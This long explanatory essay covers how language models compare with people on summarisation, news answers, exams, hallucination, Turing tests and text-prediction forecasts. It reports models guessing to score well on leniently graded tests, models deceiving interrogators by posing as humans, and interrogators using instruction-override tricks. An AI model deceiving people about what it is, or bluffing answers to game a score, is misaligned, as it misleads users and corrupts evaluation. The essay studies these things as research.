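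The definition of a broad conclusion is strict. A summary counts as overgeneralising if it states that surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract has "was associated", a difference many readers would not notice. But the specialists met the same standard. The models tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so the result does not establish how later models would do. It does show that models which matched paid writers in general quality could still fall short of specialists on a point that matters to doctors.

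### Answers about the news

An assistant that answers a question about current events has to find sources, summarise them and say which source supports which claim. One of the largest tests of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by 22 organisations, made up of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the BBC and other public broadcasters. In May and June 2025 they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers.

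They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), such as citing a page that did not support the claim, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30 to 37% for the others. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact.

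Results varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The headline figure needs care, because the graders worked for broadcasters in dispute with AI companies over the use of their material and knew they were grading AI. They graded no answers by people, so the study cannot show how a journalist with a few minutes to spare would have done. Paid versions may also have performed better. Even so, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, not counting problems with links or tone, and a newsroom would not keep a reporter with that error rate. Results did improve, though. According to the EBU, the share of answers with a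 significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of the BBC's own part of the study.

Whether models summarise as well as people depends on the document. Models reached the standard of ordinary adults early, and by 2023 they matched paid freelance writers on short news summaries. In the 2025 test, several popular models were much worse than medical specialists at summarising a conclusion without overstating its scope. For whole books, the model did worse than people in the only direct comparison, but that comparison dates from 2021 and is too old to describe current systems.

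### Exams for models

Question answering is easier to score, at least when each question has one right answer. The reading tests in the previous section supplied the document containing the answer, whereas the tests below measure a model's knowledge and its ability to reason from it.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), published a year after Barnett's post, introduced MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law and medicine. Crowd workers got 34.5% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The expert figure of about 90% is an estimate of what specialists would score in their own subjects, based partly on strong candidates' results in real exams, rather than the score of any group that took the whole test.

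GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, already above the crowd workers, and by 2025 several models scored about 90%. Scores cannot rise much further. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error, so a perfect reader would score about 93 or 94%.

A model could also score well on MMLU by recalling a web page that contains the answer. Rein and colleagues (2023) designed *GPQA* so that looking things up would not be enough to answer the questions. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. People who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and typically spent over half an hour on each question. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 39%.

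In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had scored about 78% on 198 of these questions, while specialists it had recruited scored about 70%. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 better than a person with a doctorate in every respect. The caution was reasonable, since scientists do much more than answer multiple-choice questions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. The final version has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Specialists from around the world submitted questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time got wrong. Scores at launch were all under 10%, partly because of this selection, so they are little evidence of how far models were from people.

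| Test | People | Best model at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowd workers), about 90% (specialists, estimated) | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, April 2025) |
| GPQA | 34% (non-specialists with web access), 65% (specialists) | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, on the subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no overall human score | under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, without tools) |

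OpenAI and Google reported the later scores for their own models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini scores are almost a year old, so the leading models can probably do at least as well now.

Humanity's Last Exam can rank models, but it cannot show whether one of them is at human level. It has no human score, which matters more than the exact score of the latest model. Nobody is a specialist in a hundred subjects, so any single person would do very badly. A team with one specialist per subject might do well, but the model would then be compared with a whole university. The answer key is also doubtful in places. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

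### Why models state falsehoods

A model can pass these exams and still give a confident wrong answer to a simple question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

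Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training of base models. They compare producing statements with the easier task of sorting them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the model as a sorter by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also produce errors:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

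Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. For a birthday it is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements that it rates as likely with how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

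Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can tell correct ones from incorrect ones only if they appeared in its training text. For such facts, the lowest possible error rate is close to the share that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If many birthdays appear only once, there must be many more that never appear, and a base model asked for one of those will still write a date because the text it imitates would contain one.

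The theory covers less than the word "hallucination" might suggest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the source collection could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors, so its lower limit on errors is optimistic for real models.

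The theory also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program with a list of known answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text poorly. Post-training can move a model away from imitation, so it could in principle teach the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Even GPT-2's probabilities gave some indication of which answers were right, so the model has some information for judging when to reply this way.

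Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a harder version of MMLU, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

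This second part of the argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it by examining scoring rules, not by training models under different ones. Test scores also affect a model only through what developers decide to reward. A company could reward honest uncertainty in post-training and accept slightly lower scores, so the scoring rules discourage this but don't prevent it.

### Measuring false answers

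*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Models can get these wrong because their training text contains the false answer, often many times. People gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions and the best model to 58%. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

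A model could score 100% for truthfulness by refusing to comment, so the test also records whether an answer is informative. When answers had to be both truthful and informative, the best model's score fell to 21% and people's to 87%. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score today might partly reflect memorisation. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces errors of this kind.

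*SimpleQA*, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests knowledge of rare facts. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that is unlikely to change, and OpenAI selected them to be hard for GPT-4. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model at launch, o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly. OpenAI also had another person answer a sample of the questions using the web, and about 94% of those answers matched the key. This comparison is unfair to o1-preview, which worked from memory. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search got 90%.

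The separate count of questions not attempted makes it possible to see guessing, but a ranking by correct answers still rewards it. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to grade as follows: one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

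*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. A model does best by answering when it is more confident than the threshold and otherwise admitting that it does not know.

Two hypothetical models are each given 100 questions. One answers every question, guessing if necessary, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other is more cautious. It gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and outputs "I don't know" for the other 35.

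| Grading | Loss per wrong answer | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| *t* = 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| *t* = 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 25 |
| *t* = 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −35 |

Kalai and colleagues print a loss of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The guesser's five-point lead disappears once a wrong answer loses more than a sixth of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of only 14%. At *t* = 0.9 even the cautious model would have done better by answering nothing, because it was right in 85% of the cases where it answered and the rule requires at least 90% confidence each time. The instructions should therefore state the threshold, so that a good model could answer fewer questions when mistakes are penalised more heavily.

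Real models show the same reversal. In a post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The older model is slightly better by the usual score, but if each wrong answer subtracts one point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

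The right threshold depends on the use. Guessing does no harm in a quiz, but a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case may lose a client. Barnett's economic argument concerns paid work, where mistakes usually have consequences, so the tests on which models outscore people are graded too leniently for his purpose.

Models passed the standard of ordinary adults on exam questions in 2020, and that of specialists on multiple-choice science questions in 2024. They do less well at answering only when they are right and declining otherwise. In the 2025 tests, the assistants almost never declined a question about the news, and OpenAI's newer model was still wrong on more than half of the rare facts it attempted. Neither test gave people the same questions under the same conditions, so how far models fall short of a careful professional has not been measured.

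## Testing conversation

Conversation has no answer key, because two people can both talk well while saying quite different things. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed letting the other person in the conversation judge instead.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, for instance by lying about the length of his hair, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he has a man play the woman's part. This gives the game its modern form, in which a person and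 a machine both claim to be human and the interrogator has to decide which is the person.

The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem and, after half a minute, gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would reveal it as a machine.

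Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, but others have used it as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it had fooled a third of the judges.

Turing left most of the practical details open, and they make a large difference. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one partner and judges whether it is a person. A trusting interrogator may call everyone human, which helps the machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine and can compare them directly. The organizers also have to decide how long the conversation lasts, how skilled the interrogators are, what instructions the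 machine gets and what counts as passing.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* claimed that GPT-4 passed "on some interpretations", and only in the two-party version of the test. When other researchers put older language models through three-party tests, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### The San Diego experiments

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, reported the first three-party Turing test that a machine had passed. They later published it with a longer replication as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

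The participants were 126 psychology students from the researchers' university and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machine's replies were delayed according to their length. The typical conversation was only eight messages long.

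The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a control, because interrogators choosing at random would have picked it as the human half the time.

All the language models received background such as recent news and the instructions given to the human players. The basic prompt added little more than "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." The persona prompt also described a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

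| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. But people wrote the persona, and the model did not come up with anything as effective when told only to seem human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so.

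Students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about campus life. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, but asked questions about knowledge or reasoning of the kind Turing had imagined in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

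### What a score above 50% means

Suppose the interrogator spots the machine in a share *d* of games, is misled into thinking the machine is the person in a share *m*, and guesses in the rest. The machine is then chosen in a share

*m* + (1 − *d* − *m*)/2 = 1/2 + (*m* − *d*)/2

of the games. A machine that never misleads anyone has *m* = 0 and cannot score above 50%, however perfect its imitation. ELIZA's 23% means that interrogators spotted it more often than it misled them, by 54 percentage points. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, the difference was 46 points in the other direction.

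Chance cannot plausibly explain GPT-4.5's result. Interrogators picked it as the human in 185 of 254 games, whereas guessing would have produced about 127, give or take 16.

A score of 73% also means that the two witnesses were distinguishable, since reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. The interrogators noticed a real difference but misread it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the actual person did. Jones and Bergen reply that if two people competed, one might also regularly seem more human than the other. That is fair, but it means the score depends on what interrogators currently expect of machines. Once they learn to suspect slang, the same persona could do much worse.

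The human witnesses had no persona to follow, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. So the result does not show that the model is better than people at seeming human when both are given a persona.

Scores close to 50% are harder to interpret. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve in a small sample. With 76 games, a score of 41% would pass, while with 1,000 games a system would need more than 47%. LLaMa's 45% among students came from 108 games, so its true rate there could be from about 36% to 55%. The main evidence that a machine has passed is therefore GPT-4.5's results.

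### Longer conversations and other interrogators

Five minutes gives interrogators little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not. Even with three times as long, interrogators could not reliably identify either model. GPT-5's 59% cannot be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73%, because the model changed as well as the time.

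Experts might be better at spotting language models than the participants in the three experiments were. Participants who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better than the others, but none of the experiments recruited specialists, paid people for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback. Jones and Bergen leave all three to future work. The success of the few interrogators who tried to override the model's instructions is a reason to expect training to help.

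Using a language model as the interrogator does not seem to help. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven chatbots question 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots, with up to ten questions each. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the interrogators recognised a machine in only three of 98 attempts. All three machines had been given a short instruction to act human, and their tidy, structured answers gave them away. No interrogator caught a chatbot playing a 21-year-old runner who liked jazz trumpet and made typing errors. That persona cut the chatbots' answers to an average of 39 words, close to the volunteers' 38.

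In the largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, word association and describing images. They found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

### Imitation and good conversation

With the basic prompts, interrogators picked GPT-4o as the human about as often as they picked ELIZA. GPT-4o is nevertheless better at conversation. It can discuss almost any subject, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something an AI would know.

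Turing anticipated part of this problem. He noted that slow arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine, and that a machine might likewise think well but imitate a man badly. He called this objection to his test very strong, but thought it would not matter if a machine passed anyway. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system converses.

Google tried a more direct measure in 2020 with its chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark, while a reply about a favourite player is specific. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. A program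 that answered everything with "I don't know" could score no more than 50%, because its replies would never be specific.

Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and the best of the other chatbots 56%. So a model that Google announced less than a year after Barnett's post was already close to people on this measure. But the measure is easy to do well on, because a reply can be sensible and specific but false, and the rating does not measure whether the conversation gets anything done.

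Laban and colleagues tested this last point in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem, split the instructions into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Giving all the pieces in a single message caused little loss, so most of the drop came from spreading them over several turns.

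The models often attempted a full answer before they had all the information, whereas a person unsure what a client wanted could ask. The models then kept their early assumptions even when later messages contradicted them. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so the 39% figure does not measure how far models are from human level, and newer models may do better. Still, the weakness matters for Barnett's economic argument, because clients seldom state everything they want in their first message. A chat with a stranger about the weekend would not reveal this weakness, because later messages need not depend on earlier ones.

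### The Kapor and Kurzweil bet

A much longer Turing test will settle a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted that no computer would have passed the test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then say whether each candidate is human or a machine and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to do two things:

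- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- obtain a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people.

| | Turing's forecast | Jones and Bergen | Kapor and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per interrogator | two | two | four |
| Length | 5 minutes | 5 or 15 minutes in all | 2 hours with each candidate |
| Interrogators | average | students and Prolific participants | three judges chosen by a committee |
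| Standard | wrong at least 30% of the time | machine's score not significantly below 50% | both conditions above |

Kapor and Kurzweil each choose one member of the committee, and those two choose a third. The rules do not require expert judges, but Kapor's side can press for experts. The judges may not use other computers to enhance their intelligence, which presumably rules out help from an AI.

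The bet's rules set a firm deadline but do less to limit the role of luck. There are only three judges, and a computer whose conversation was exactly as humanlike as a person's would have only slightly better than even odds of meeting the ranking condition. But Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, and the computer needs to pass only one. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions. A computer with a 40% chance of passing each of three independent sessions would have a 78% chance of passing at least one.

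Kurzweil did not treat Eugene Goostman's performance in 2014 as a win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript. He expected a long run of dubious claims before a real success. The San Diego results do not settle the bet either, because the conversations were far too short. In April 2026 the bet's web page still listed it as open.

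In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would pass under the bet's rules in time. In October 2025 they gave it an 85% chance. On a separate Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the central estimate for the first pass was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

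### Deception and credulity

Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". A model that says it is an AI loses immediately, so training an assistant to be honest makes it worse at the test. In the Paris experiment, Anthropic's model Claude at first refused to pose as a human and agreed only after the researchers explained that it was for a study.

Critics also object that a machine can score well because interrogators are credulous. People have attributed human qualities to simple programs ever since ELIZA. The three-party format partly addresses this because an interrogator who finds both witnesses convincing still has to choose one. Inattentive interrogators move a machine's score towards 50%, which can make a weak system look better than it is, but guessing alone cannot lift the score above 50%. Interrogators in San Diego chose the person over ELIZA about three times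 out of four, so most of them must have been paying some attention.

Stricter rules could remove much of judges' remaining credulity. A test with two hours of questions from trained judges who are paid for correct verdicts would be far harder to pass than one with eight messages exchanged with a student. Success under those conditions would be difficult to attribute to small talk and slang.

But stricter rules don't remove the deception. The bet explicitly allows the computer and the human candidates to invent their life histories, and a better judge only means that the computer must deceive more convincingly. The ability in Barnett's forecast can be tested without deception.

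Turing described an alternative in the same paper, the oral examination. An examiner questions a single candidate to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet why a line mentions a summer's day when a spring day might do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. Judges could put such questions to a machine and to people, knowing which was which, and have others mark the written answers without knowing who gave them. The machine would then have no reason to fake arithmetic mistakes to seem human.

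## Projecting the date from text prediction

Barnett had not calculated his figure of twenty years. To calculate a date, he needed a score that researchers had recorded for many years and a value of that score that marks human level. In 2021 he tried to supply both, using how well a language model predicts text, which is the score that training directly improves.

### Entropy, loss and perplexity

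The measure comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who studied how much information a message carries. If someone gives an event a probability *p* and the event happens, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin produces one bit of surprise on every flip. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.152 bits and tails carries 3.322, so the average is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits

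This average is the coin's entropy. No forecaster can get below it in the long run, because what remains is luck.

A forecaster with the wrong odds does worse. Someone who believes that the same coin lands heads 80% of the time averages 0.522 bits of surprise. That figure is the cross-entropy, and the extra 0.053 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones. A language model's cross-entropy loss, its average surprise at each token of real text, splits in the same way:

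loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

Training can reduce only the second part.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. It is 2 for the fair coin and 1.38 for the biased one, if the forecaster knows the odds. A model with a perplexity of 20 per word has the same average loss as a forecaster guessing among 20 equally likely words. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

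In the early 1950s Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. To compare this with a model scored on whole words, multiply by the length of a word and raise 2 to the result. In the Penn Treebank, a collection of text often used to test language models, the average word has 5.6 characters:

0.6 × 5.6 = 3.36 bits per word, and 2^3.36 ≈ 10

1.3 × 5.6 = 7.28 bits per word, and 2^7.28 ≈ 155

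The range is wide, and it is sensitive to word length, which is in the exponent. With words of 5.1 characters, another common estimate, the perplexity range is about 8 to 99. GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 20.5, which converts to 0.78 bits per character.

### Barnett's 2021 extrapolation

GPT-3 had therefore already passed Shannon's upper figure, which came from asking people to guess the next character of a text. Barnett did not count this as human-level language because he thought people can understand English well and still be bad at guessing characters. He set his threshold at the entropy of English itself, for which he mainly used Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character. He admitted that a model at this threshold would strictly be superhuman, since it would predict text as well as anything could.

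He used the record scores listed on Papers With Code, a website where users submit benchmark results. He kept the language-modelling benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the records over time and calculated when the line would reach the threshold.

He fitted the lines in two ways. The first used one point for each new record, at its publication date. The second used one point every two weeks for the record at that time, so long stretches without progress counted for more.

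The first method gave a median date of 18 June 2022 across the benchmarks and a mean of 23 December 2024. The mean was later because some benchmarks gave very late dates, including 2034 for the character-level Penn Treebank, though others gave dates less than a year away. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits shifted the dates by a few years at most. Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two. His central estimate was the mid-2020s.

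He listed several faults himself. He had not measured the entropy of each benchmark's text, and had relied instead on a 70-year-old estimate for English in general. The website's records were incomplete and unreliable. Some of the models had used extra training data, which arguably made their scores unfair. He had also fitted straight lines without checking that the trends were linear.

The last fault is the most serious. A straight line that falls to 0.6 bits eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for a loss. Progress has to slow down as a model approaches the entropy of the text, so the line is least reliable near the threshold, and Barnett's projected date depends on its accuracy there.

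The mid-2020s now look like a fair guess for his weaker standard, since by then models matched paid freelancers on short news summaries and passed for human in short conversations. But neither result depended on a model reaching the entropy of English, so they are weak evidence for the method.

### People are bad at predicting text

Barnett also cited a second estimate of human level, a perplexity of about 12 per word, from a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues. They predicted human-level performance in ten to twenty years, between 2027 and 2037. The perplexity of 12 is close to the 10 derived from Shannon's lower estimate, so the two estimates seemed to support each other.

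Shen and colleagues never measured anyone's predictions, though. As Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shen's team asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They plotted this ratio against perplexity for the models of the time, fitted a curve, and extended it far beyond the best model until it reached the ratio for human-written sentences. That ratio was only about eight to one, because raters judged some human sentences clearly inhuman. If the raters had made no such mistakes, the ratio would have been infinite and the method would have given no sensible answer.

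Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments to measure directly how well people predict text. In the first, 60 people, recruited from the researchers' laboratory and a Facebook group, guessed each next token in passages of web text and saw the right answer after each guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

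Part of the gap comes from asking participants to predict tokens when they had not studied how the models' vocabulary divides words into them. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. It is unclear whether it shrank because fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

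A count of right guesses doesn't measure how sure the guesser was, so the second experiment estimated perplexity. Since nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, 54 people saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from the smallest GPT-2, and gave the probability that each was real. Shlegeris and colleagues combined these answers to estimate the probability people would have given the real token. The estimated human perplexity was higher than the smallest GPT-2's.

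This second result is weaker because it covers only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and people who understand a text may still be bad at putting numbers on their confidence. But the first experiment avoids the problem with probabilities, and Shlegeris and colleagues cite a separate study in which 50 people predicted a podcast transcript. Together the 50 people got 28% right, and GPT-2 got 36%.

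So the smallest GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting text before Barnett wrote his 2019 post, though it got no more than 1% of factual questions right. If predicting text as well as people meant using language as well as they do, his forecast would have come true before he made it, with a program that wrote too poorly for paid work.

Predicting text differs from writing it because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to every plausible one. A model can predict much better by learning how often people write "that's" instead of "that is", though this hardly affects whether its own writing makes sense. Knowing more names and facts than one person could remember also helps a model predict web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that this knowledge may confound the comparison between models and people,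 and that a model could predict better than people and still plan badly.

Lower loss still tends to go with better performance. Google's researchers found that versions of the chatbot Meena with lower perplexity got better ratings for conversation. But we can't use such a correlation to find the loss at which a model becomes as good as a person. The loss people achieve when they predict text is far too easy a threshold, and no person could meet a threshold set at the entropy of English.

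### Scaling laws

Barnett's 2021 method had another weakness: it treated progress as something that happens with time, when much of it came from larger models and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already measured this relationship. They trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed simple power laws. With enough data, a model with *N* parameters has a loss of

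L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% if the developer divides it well between a larger model and more text.

These curves fall towards zero, but the loss on real text cannot reach zero, so Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves must level off. Their formulas for compute and for data even contradict each other if extended far enough. They suggested that the point where the formulas cross, at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Their text has about 4.3 characters per token, so this is 0.57 bits per character, very close to Shannon's lower figure. However, they warned that the crossing point was highly uncertain.

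Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the levelling-off into the formula. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which should be the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by having finite parameters, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats.

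The formula shows how a developer can waste compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. DeepMind had given its model Gopher 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute for Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size that trained on more than four times as much text. Putting both into the formula gives:

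| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The difference in loss looks small, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the exam questions of MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%.

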